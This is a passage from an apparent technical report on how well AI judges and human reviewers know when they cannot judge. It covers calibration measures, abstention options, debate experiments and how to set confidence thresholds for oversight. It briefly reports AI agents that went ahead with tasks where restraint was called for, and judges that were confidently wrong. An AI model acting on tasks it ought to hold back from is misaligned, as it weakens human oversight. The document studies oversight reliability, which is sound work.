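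Radharapu and colleagues explain that on easy cases the probes were too cautious, while the judges' stated confidence, which is nearly always high, looked well calibrated because the judges were nearly always right. If a wrong verdict has serious consequences, excess caution is preferable, since it leads to unnecessary escalations rather than missed errors. Probes aren't always better calibrated on hard cases either. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, majority voting had a lower ECE on JudgeBench (0.100) than the probe did (0.126).

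A probe can also be trained for ranking instead of calibration, and so can any other estimator. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from simulated annotators and learns a confidence function from pairs of verdicts. One verdict in each pair agrees with people and the other doesn't, and the training penalises the function unless it scores the first higher by some margin. The size of the margin matters because of a bound that the paper proves:

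expected ranking error ≤ ranking error on the training pairs at that margin + complexity term

A wider margin is harder to satisfy on the training pairs, but it shrinks the complexity term, which accounts for the risk that the ranking fails on new cases. The training procedure therefore chooses the margin along with the ranking function. The learned ranking was more accurate than the heuristic signals, and it more often let a judge meet a target rate of agreement with people. Accurate ranking is a better objective for abstention than low ECE, because a threshold separates cases by their rank.

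Developers who would rather not train anything can use a decision model, a judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The first, TypeSafe's Jev, appeared in September 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, cheap language models on nine sets of human judgments. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, both decision models' confidence ranked their errors better than chance. They could therefore serve as a first judge that escalates doubtful cases, as Jev does in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026).

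### How overconfident are the judges?

Tian and colleagues measured the confidence of 14 judges on JudgeBench using the judges' stated numbers, their agreement across ten samples, and their token probabilities. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 with stated numbers, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with sample agreement, so switching between these methods would not have made it well calibrated. The best judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of pairs and still had an ECE of 0.12.

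Confidences in this test were mostly between 90% and 100%. When confidences are that high, ECE largely measures how often the judge is wrong, so weak judges look worst. But judges with similar accuracy can still have different ECEs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right on 64% and 63% of pairs, with ECEs of 0.18 and 0.26. The figures for the weakest judges may be unreliable. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the wrong answers were unusually convincing or that the scoring counted unusable replies as errors.

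All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, but at least one newer model is also overconfident. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) reports a pilot with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings (statements of what an earlier case decided) the passage was citing. In some items, Demir had removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding in 60% of those items, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its ECE over the whole pilot was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

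Still, abstaining whenever the judge's confidence fell below 0.90 reduced the wrong picks to about the level of a decision model with a veto. But choosing that threshold required labelled cases.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Low confidence can mean either "I don't know" or "Maybe", and a team with a limited labelling budget needs to tell the judge's ignorance from real disagreement among the experts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, does this with a judge that predicts how a whole pool of experts would split. Its total uncertainty about the next label divides exactly into two parts:

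H(m) = E[ H(p) ] + I

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible labels. The true split among the experts is p, and m is the best current estimate of it. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among experts, no matter how many give labels, and I is how much one more label would reveal about p.

To calculate these, Lail treats the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels and adds the real labels to it. A regression on the labels already collected estimates how many labels the prediction should count as. Suppose that number is five, and the judge predicts an even split on two items. One item has no expert labels yet, and the other has ten, divided five and five. The estimate is an even split for both, so their total uncertainty is the same. But the first estimate rests on the equivalent of five labels and the second on fifteen, so the next expert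 should label the first item.

Lail tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people each judged whether one follows from the other. When a tenth of the items went to experts, choosing them by ignorance removed 83% more error in the predicted splits than choosing by total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, sending the items with the fewest labels first, did about as well. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so the choice of items depended almost entirely on their label counts, and the experiment doesn't show that the method can find subjects a judge is ignorant about.

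A companion test gives one more reason to distrust stated confidence. The same judge predicted the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. The judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted. Its predictions were equally far off in both cases.

### Setting a threshold or offering a "cannot judge" option

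Letting the judge answer "cannot judge" would be simpler than asking it for probabilities. Demir's main experiment compares the two approaches on 5,314 legal items, of which 1,670 have no correct holding. Every model could choose "none of these". When no holding was correct, the six language models that returned only an answer still picked one in 38% to 86% of items. Four decision models also returned probabilities, and when their most probable answer was counted as their choice, they wrongly picked a holding in 30% to 61% of those items. Jev had the lowest rate, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that had a correct holding, compared with under 8% for every language model.

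A probability for "none of these" lets the user adjust the balance between missed and wrong abstentions, which isn't possible when the model only picks an option. Going by its most probable answer, Perplexity's decision model recognised 43.5% of the items with no correct holding and wrongly abstained on 1.8% of the others. Lowering the probability required for "none of these" raised these figures to 57.7% and 4.2%. However, an adjustable threshold doesn't make a model better. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 62.2% without one, at the same 4.2% rate of wrong abstentions.

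Judges often ignore the option to abstain. Rao and Callison-Burch offered "cannot assess" on two sets of yes/no criteria, with an instruction to use it rarely. No judge chose it, although each got between 19% and 30% of the verdicts wrong. On 3,414 graded judgments, where the option could also mean "not applicable", the judges chose it between 12 and 36 times. Most of those choices concerned a single criterion, whether a chatbot recovers from its errors, in conversations where it may have made none. Human raters often answered "N/A" there too. The judges were using the option sensibly, but they were using it to report that a question didn't apply rather than that they were unsure of the answer.

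The wording of the prompt can also change how often a judge abstains. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a Qwen judge declined to choose between two answers in 73% of 1,000 comparisons under one prompt and in 89% under another. Judges also differ under the same wording. When *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges of text and images answer "N/A", GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so on nearly half of one group of deliberately biased samples, while LLaVA-Critic, a model built for judging, rarely did.

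Larger studies suggest that models also abstain too rarely on tasks other than judging. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 with no proper answer because the facts are unknown, the premise is false or key details are missing. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Models given extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less than the versions they were built from, and often gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

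The models in that study are now old, but *AgentAbstain* found a similar gap in July 2026 among 17 newer models working as agents. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting, which suggests the imbalance isn't inevitable.

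For an AI judge, a threshold on a tested confidence is the safer main mechanism. An option to abstain is still worth having because it lets the judge record a reason. *Cherry-pick Override* points out that a single confidence score can't distinguish conflicting evidence from too little evidence. The judge can use the option for cases that are incomplete, contradictory or outside its instructions, while the threshold catches other cases that the judge seems likely to get wrong.

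### From answering questions to judging answers

Much of what researchers know about confidence comes from models that answer questions, and only some of it applies to judges. The methods carry over, and so do some comparisons between them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that when reasoning models answered questions, probes were better calibrated than stated numbers and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues found that probes were also better calibrated for judges on hard cases.

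A confidence measure that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. Jung and colleagues note that earlier studies had found token probabilities and stated numbers reliable on questions with few possible answers. But both measures were badly overconfident when the task was choosing the better of two replies, which also has few possible answers. One explanation is that the reference label for a preference is what most people would choose, rather than a correct answer, so a judge can be as accurate as a typical person and still overestimate how many others would agree.

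*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to state a probability for their answers to 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Stated probabilities from the strongest models are evidently worth testing again in judges, but a good score on quiz questions doesn't establish how reliable those probabilities will be when the models act as judges.

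Overseers will also work near the edge of their ability, where even the newest models' confidence estimates can be far off. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. AI judges also often give inflated estimates that rank cases usefully. This is easier to manage than poor ranking, because labelled cases can be used to correct the scale.

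AbstentionBench results apply only in part to judges. Poor scores suggest that a model will seldom volunteer that it can't tell, as Rao and Callison-Burch observed. But they don't mean that it will judge replies to unanswerable questions badly, because a judge can often give a correct verdict by rejecting a confident reply.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the developer can see of the model, then on the budget and the number of labels.

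1. **Label some of the judge's real work.** Suppose there are 200 labelled verdicts, a fifth of them wrong. An AUROC of 0.70 then has a standard error of nearly 0.05, which is enough to tell a useful signal from a coin flip but not to choose between two similar ones. The labels should come from the task the judge will do, because Afrin and Shihab showed that corrections fitted on other tasks can make decisions worse.

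2. **Try the cheapest signals first.** With text access only, ask for a stated number. If the judge compares pairs, also run it in both orders and abstain when the pick changes. With token probabilities, use the probability of the verdict, averaged over both orders for pairs. These take at most two runs, and there is no reason to pay for more if one of them ranks errors well enough.

3. **Spend more only where it could help.** Ten samples are worth trying for a judge that gives only text and scores one answer at a time, since there is no order to swap. If several people have annotated examples, simulated annotators are an alternative at five runs per verdict. With thousands of labels and access to the model's internals, train a probe, which costs almost nothing per verdict afterwards. If the criteria are short and closed, test a decision model as well.

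4. **Compare the candidates by selective risk at an affordable coverage.** If experts can review 20% of cases, the best signal is the one that leaves the fewest errors in the other 80%. ECE can't answer that question, as the stated numbers in *SCOPE* show.

5. **Fit the scale last.** With a few hundred spare labels, the developer can correct the confidence or set a threshold directly. With fewer, it is better to treat the signal as a ranking and escalate a fixed share from the bottom. With no labels at all, none of these numbers is a probability anyone should rely on, and the first money should go to step 1.

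6. **Keep the judge, prompt and sampling settings fixed afterwards.** A new version of any of them can change the scale or the ranking, and then the comparison has to be run again.

If no candidate confidence measure distinguishes the judge's errors from its correct judgments better than chance, the developer needs a different judge for that class of work or has to send all of it to people.

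## How well human judges know what they cannot judge

When an AI judge is unsure, the case usually goes to a person, and people also supply most of the reference labels used to test AI judges. But people can be confidently wrong about things they don't understand, so their confidence needs to be checked for calibration and error ranking, just as a model's does.

### Asking people how sure they are

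The most useful thing to ask for is a probability. In the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges divided 100% between two answers after each round, then chose to stop or to pay a small penalty for another round. Their final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05 · t

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Like the Brier score, the logarithm is a proper scoring rule. If a judge thinks an answer has a chance q of being right and reports r, the expected score before the penalty is

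q · log₂(r) + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − r)

This is highest when r = q, so judges do best by reporting what they believe. The interface also showed them what they would score if they turned out to be right or wrong:

| Probability given to the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The scoring rule penalizes large exaggerations much more than small ones. A judge who says 95% but is right 88% of the time loses about 0.05 points per verdict compared with saying 88%, the same as the penalty for one extra round. Saying 99% would lose 0.28 points. The incentive was also mild because the researchers paid judges by the hour and used the scores only for a leaderboard.

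Rating scales are quicker. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used five levels from 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, to 100%. Because each level is a percentage, the ratings can be used to calculate calibration. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). A rating of 60 there doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, so the ratings can be used to rank verdicts and set a threshold, but they are of little use for measuring calibration.

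A "can't assess" box records an abstention directly and lets the reviewer give a reason, such as a missing document. But each reviewer sets their own threshold for using it, so two equally unsure people may choose differently. If reviewers give probabilities instead, whoever runs the oversight can set one threshold for everyone. Bowman and colleagues combined people's answers by multiplying probabilities, so their lowest rating, 25%, worked much like an abstention. It spread a person's vote evenly over the four options and had no influence on the result.

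The last source of confidence is agreement between raters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), several people judged each question. Individual judges of debates were right 88% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 95% to 98% of the time. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that every rater makes, and it is best measured before the raters talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues had small groups of judges discuss a debate they had all read, the discussion left their accuracy unchanged at about 62%.

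### What psychologists learned about overconfidence

Psychologists studied calibration long before AI oversight existed, and found that people are often overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on very easy ones, because they don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. That is a bad sign for oversight, which needs human judgment most when the work is hard.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggested that people are overconfident partly because they try to justify the answer they have chosen, looking for evidence that supports it and disregarding evidence against it. The experimenters therefore had people list reasons for and against each option before choosing. This kind of change to the task has been moderately successful at reducing overconfidence.

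Training also improves calibration, within limits. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice), 153 business students forecast college football results over 11 weeks, and less than 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence.

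Reducing people's overconfidence doesn't necessarily improve how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call discrimination. The same is true of rescaling a model's confidence. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, measured overconfidence and discrimination separately and found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence.

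### Confidence with an AI assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested how using a chatbot that often makes mistakes affects people's confidence when they answer difficult questions. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY benchmark, with five minutes for each. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, far weaker than current ones.

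| Task | Help | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | None | 54% | 57.2% | 6 |
| Exam questions | Assistant | 80% | 75.4% | 12 |
| Story questions | None | 38% | 48.6% | 17 |
| Story questions | Assistant | 75% | 76.8% | 7 |

The calibration error in the table is the simple average of the gaps at the five confidence levels, in percentage points. Unlike the ECE, it gives a rarely used level as much weight as a common one.

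The assistant raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, by 26 points against 18 on the exam questions and by 37 against 28 on the stories. Calibration still improved on the stories, because people working alone had been underconfident by about 11 points and the extra confidence brought them close to their true accuracy. It got worse on the exam questions, where people had been underconfident by only 3 points and ended up overconfident by 5. Better calibration with the assistant may therefore mean only that people had been underconfident without it, not that they had become better at recognising its mistakes.

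A later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that people in the exam task were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. The researchers suggest that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting what the assistant said. People who do this know the limits of their own knowledge, but they still can't tell when the assistant is wrong. They will also have fewer answers to contribute as models learn more.

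The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one from each task because that person's unaided performance was much better than the others'.

### Confidence when judging debates

Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with a debate between two experts than with a consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges hadn't, so the judges relied on the experts' arguments and short quotations from the stories.

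Of the 413 sessions, 154 were human debates and 96 were human consultancies, and GPT-4 played the experts in the rest. Judges were right in 84% of the human debates, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11, and in 74% of the human consultancies, with an ECE of 0.17. With GPT-4 as the expert, the ECE was 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies.

Judges of human debates were generally underconfident when they gave probabilities below 90%, but judges in all four settings were overconfident above 90%. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time, only four points above their overall accuracy. This overconfidence is a problem because oversight can fail gracefully only if judges are unsure when they are wrong.

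Some of the errors look avoidable. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before either debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round in those cases would be an easy fix. The judges also differed in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, which means the others were right in about 79% of theirs.

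Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Their human judges were underconfident in debates. In debates where the judge couldn't ask questions, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. Several factors may explain why these judges did better at the top of the scale. They couldn't report more than 95% confidence, they had five weeks of practice, and the researchers had selected 21 of the 30 recruits for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations.

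Even these selected judges differed in accuracy and Brier score, much more in consultancies than in debates, mainly because of the cases where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. The judge can't easily tell whether the consultant is hiding a damaging passage or no such passage exists. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage if there is one.

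### Why the top of the scale matters most

Overconfidence does the most harm in the verdicts people feel surest about, because nobody rechecks them. If a reviewer is 60% confident but right only half the time, the case will still go to someone else under almost any sensible threshold, whereas a verdict given with 99% confidence takes effect.

Small differences in confidence also matter more near 100%, where they change the expected number of errors by a larger proportion. Going from 55% to 59% reduces the expected errors in 100 verdicts from 45 to 41, while going from 95% to 99% reduces them from 5 to 1.

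In Bowman and colleagues' exam task, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of 100 questions. At that confidence, about one of the 84 answers should have been wrong, but 16 were, an accuracy of 81%. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a wrong verdict means a loss of 100 and a review by a perfect expert means a loss of 2. Chow's rule would keep all 84 answers because 99% is above the 98% threshold, and the errors would add up to a loss of 1,600. If the expert reviewed all 84 instead, the loss would be 168.

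The maximum confidence rating didn't identify especially reliable answers. The vote was wrong on 22% of all the questions, and answering only at maximum confidence would have reduced the error rate to 19%.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on what happens when judges know that an AI system is usually right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability before and after talking to an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of the four.

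Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, about half as far in log-odds as when it was right.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both options. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall Brier score was worse, probably because the others deferred more to the chatbot, which was usually right. Someone who always accepted its answer with 75% confidence would have been perfectly calibrated and more accurate than the average participant, but would have caught none of its mistakes. A judge can therefore get a good calibration score just by deferring to a system with a known success rate.

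The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, reporting their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this didn't help. Those with the list were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without it.

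After researching GPT-4's answer, people were more confident in it than they had been after just reading it, even when it was wrong. The same was true of later participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer while researching it, whatever they believed at the start. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. People may have become more confident whenever they could confirm any of GPT-4's claims, even ones that didn't settle the question.

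A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but it suggests that individual skill matters a lot.

### What newer experiments add

Experiments with newer AI systems give more evidence that hearing only one side doesn't improve people's judgment and can leave them overconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates improved judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Consultancies, in which judges heard only one side, worsened the score from 0.266 to 0.335 and left judges significantly overconfident at the top of the confidence scale.

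Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%. Consultancy barely changed it, from 51% to 49%.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI system's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people performed better with AI but also overestimated their performance more.

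In Carro and colleagues' debates, keeping only the verdicts that human judges gave a confidence rating of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one more percentage point.

| Experiment | Most confident verdicts | Share of all verdicts | Accuracy, all verdicts | Accuracy, most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Group vote at 99% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
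| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | Group vote at 99% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | 95% or more | Not reported | 84% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, debates | 75% or more | 65% | 88% | 94% |
| Carro and colleagues, debates | Rating of 85 or more | 28% | 61% | 75% |

The largest gain from selecting by confidence is in the last row, but a quarter of those verdicts were still wrong. Khan and colleagues' result is still the strongest evidence for relying on human confidence. Their debaters could quote from a story, and software checked each quotation, so the judges had some evidence they could trust. Carro and colleagues' judges had no such check, and many overseers won't have one either.

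### Recording and checking human confidence

A reviewer should give a verdict and a probability before seeing the AI system's answer or any assistance, and again afterwards. The first probability shows what the reviewer could judge alone, and the change shows the effect of the assistance. On a set of labelled cases, the developer can compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. If confidence rises equally in both groups, the assistance isn't helping reviewers find errors.

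Reviewers should give both probabilities before they see the AI system's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the confidence an AI system displays, so a reviewer who has already seen "97%" is no longer giving an independent second opinion.

Most of the benefit of training probably comes early, so one session of about 200 labelled cases is a reasonable start. The cases should come from the reviewer's actual work, because calibration learned on one task may not carry over to another. Afterwards, reviewers should see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Learning the right answer after each case may not be enough, since judges in experiments by Bowman and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues had that feedback and were still overconfident in the judgements they were surest of.

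The most confident verdicts should be checked separately, because an average over all verdicts can hide a problem with them. Suppose an expert rechecks 100 verdicts that reviewers gave with at least 95% confidence. No more than about five should be wrong. If 12 are wrong, as the error rate in Michael and colleagues' debates would suggest, the probability of that many errors by bad luck is less than 1%. If there are enough cases, the developer should also check each reviewer individually, since one person's excellent record can hide another's poor one.

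If verdicts in the top group are less accurate than stated, the developer can replace the stated 95% with the measured accuracy, say 88%. That is below the 93% threshold for keeping a verdict in the earlier example with the fallible expert, so these reviewers would have to escalate even the cases they feel sure about.

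## Setting the confidence threshold and the abstention rate

When an overseer attaches a confidence to each verdict, the developer must decide how much confidence is enough to accept the verdict. They can start from the coverage they need or from an error rate they can tolerate. If experts can review 20% of cases, the threshold is the confidence below which 20% of cases fall, and the developer can find it without labels. Starting from a tolerable error rate is harder, because the developer can count errors only on labelled cases but needs a guarantee about unlabelled ones.

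### Drawing the risk–coverage curve

To draw the curve, a developer runs the overseer on N labelled cases, sorts the verdicts from most to least confident, and accepts them one at a time from the top. After i verdicts, coverage is i/N and the selective risk is the share of those i verdicts that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every i gives the curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for the area under it (AURC):

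Rᵢ = (1/i) · (e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ)

AURC = (1/N) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

Here eⱼ is 1 if the j-th most confident verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The AURC is therefore the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For the judge with 820 right and 180 wrong verdicts, taking tied verdicts in random order:

| Ranking of the 1,000 verdicts | Risk at 60% coverage | Risk at 85% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC |
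|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of confidence | 6.7% | 12.9% | 18% | 0.089 |
| Constant 0.82 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 0.180 |
| Ideal | 0% | 3.5% | 18% | 0.017 |

Comparing two overseers is only meaningful at the same coverage or the same risk. The three-level judge and its inflated copy have very different error rates at a threshold of 0.9, but the same error rate at 60% coverage. Any judge that tends to be less confident when it is wrong can also look more accurate by answering fewer cases. A developer can compare error rates at the coverage that the experts' time allows, or set a maximum error rate and prefer the judge that covers more cases without exceeding it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, compares confidence measures in the second way over a range of target risks, and checks on fresh data that the risk stays within the target.

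A better curve doesn't necessarily mean better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the advantage of models trained to abstain seemed to come mostly from better answers rather than better choices about when to decline. Somebody picking an overseer may not care where the improvement came from, but anyone who wants to know whether an overseer recognises its limits should also look at its accuracy without abstention.

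### What the area leaves out

The AURC is convenient for ranking methods, but it depends on both a judge's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks its errors. A judge whose confidence is pure noise has an AURC equal to its error rate. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it scores 0.05 and beats the three-level judge's 0.089, even though its confidence gives no indication of which verdicts are wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that the score still depends on accuracy after the area of an ideal ranking is subtracted to isolate the quality of the confidence.

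They also show that a few confident errors can dominate the AURC. An error at the top of the confidence ranking counts in the selective risk at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is one of only a handful of verdicts. With 1,000 verdicts, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as one in 500th place. In a test on small photographs, one classifier had a better AURC than its rival despite being less accurate and worse at ranking its errors, largely because the rival had four early mistakes out of 446. Many of the most confident "errors" were ambiguous or mislabelled images. An overseer's reference labels contain mistakes too, and a good judge may be most confident in the cases where the label is wrong.

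Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with the share of all cases, accepted or not, that are both accepted and wrong. The area under this new curve (AUGRC) depends only on accuracy, a, and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

The three-level judge scores 0.053 and the constant judge 0.090. Averaged over all thresholds, the three-level judge therefore lets an undetected error through on 5.3% of cases. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. On five of six image datasets, switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 confidence measures. But *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies rare diseases, points out that the formula makes AUGRC redundant for choosing between confidence measures on the same verdicts. Accuracy is then fixed, so AUGRC always ranks the measures in the same order as AUROC.

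The area under a curve cannot show which overseer is better at the threshold the developer will use, because two overseers' curves can cross. In one comparison of two confidence scores in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score did better over the whole curve, but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point. Neither difference was statistically clear.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also treats all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage while one makes more serious errors, and that the AURC can even give the better score to the system that does worse when errors are weighted by severity. A monitor that approves fraudulent payments and one that blocks honest ones could have identical curves. Weighting each error by its severity when calculating the risk fixes this.

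AURC also depends on how the area is calculated. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published AURC and could not tell what range of coverage the original had used. For a model with 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking scores about 0.01 if the area stops at 73.7% coverage and about 0.08 if it covers the whole curve. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one common program placed cases with equal confidence in arbitrary order, which adds noise, and that another let the risk drop to zero after the last threshold, which rewards methods with many ties. AI judges that state their confidence in round numbers produce many ties. A developer should therefore draw a point only where the confidence changes, and read the curve near the coverage they expect to use.

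### Two thresholds that fail

Someone who wants 90% accuracy might set the threshold at 0.9. With a calibrated judge, this is too strict, because every accepted verdict has at least a 90% chance of being right and most have more. If the target is 85%, a threshold of 0.85 accepts 600 of the three-level judge's verdicts, but a threshold of 0.7 would accept 850, and 87% of them would still be right. With an overconfident judge, such as the inflated one, setting the threshold equal to the target accuracy is too lenient.

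AI judges are usually overconfident, so the rule accepts too many wrong verdicts. Jung and colleagues tested it with GPT-4-turbo on ChatArena, a collection of chatbot conversations with human preferences. They set a target of 85% agreement with people and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo gave a verdict on 95.2% of cases and met the target in 0.1% of the splits. Badshah and colleagues found much the same with four open judges on three benchmarks. They set a 10% limit on errors, and the error rate exceeded it in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, by as much as 15 percentage points.

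The developer can instead collect a labeled calibration set, count the errors at each threshold, and pick the lowest threshold that meets the target. This rule also fails about half the time. In Jung and colleagues' ChatArena test, GPT-4-turbo with a threshold chosen this way met the target on new cases in only 54.4% of splits.

The rule fails because it lowers the threshold until the observed error rate sits just under the target, leaving no margin for chance variation. If the calibration cases were slightly easier than average, the true error rate is above the target. Searching hundreds of thresholds makes this worse, because the rule tends to pick one at which the judge happened to do well. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the problem by tuning a threshold to each of several targets and averaging the gap between the target and the error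 rate on new cases. That average penalises a threshold for being too strict as much as for being too lenient. If errors do more harm than abstentions, counting how often the error rate exceeds the target is more useful.

### A threshold with a stated chance of failure

Jung and colleagues' method leaves a margin for bad luck and calculates how large it has to be. It has five steps.

1. Choose a target risk α and a permitted failure probability δ. With both at 10%, the developer wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, and accepts a one-in-ten chance that the threshold misses this target.
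2. Run the judge on a calibration set of labelled cases and record each verdict, its confidence and whether it matches the label.
3. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted verdicts, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold, R⁺. It is the largest rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

R⁺ = max { R : P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ }

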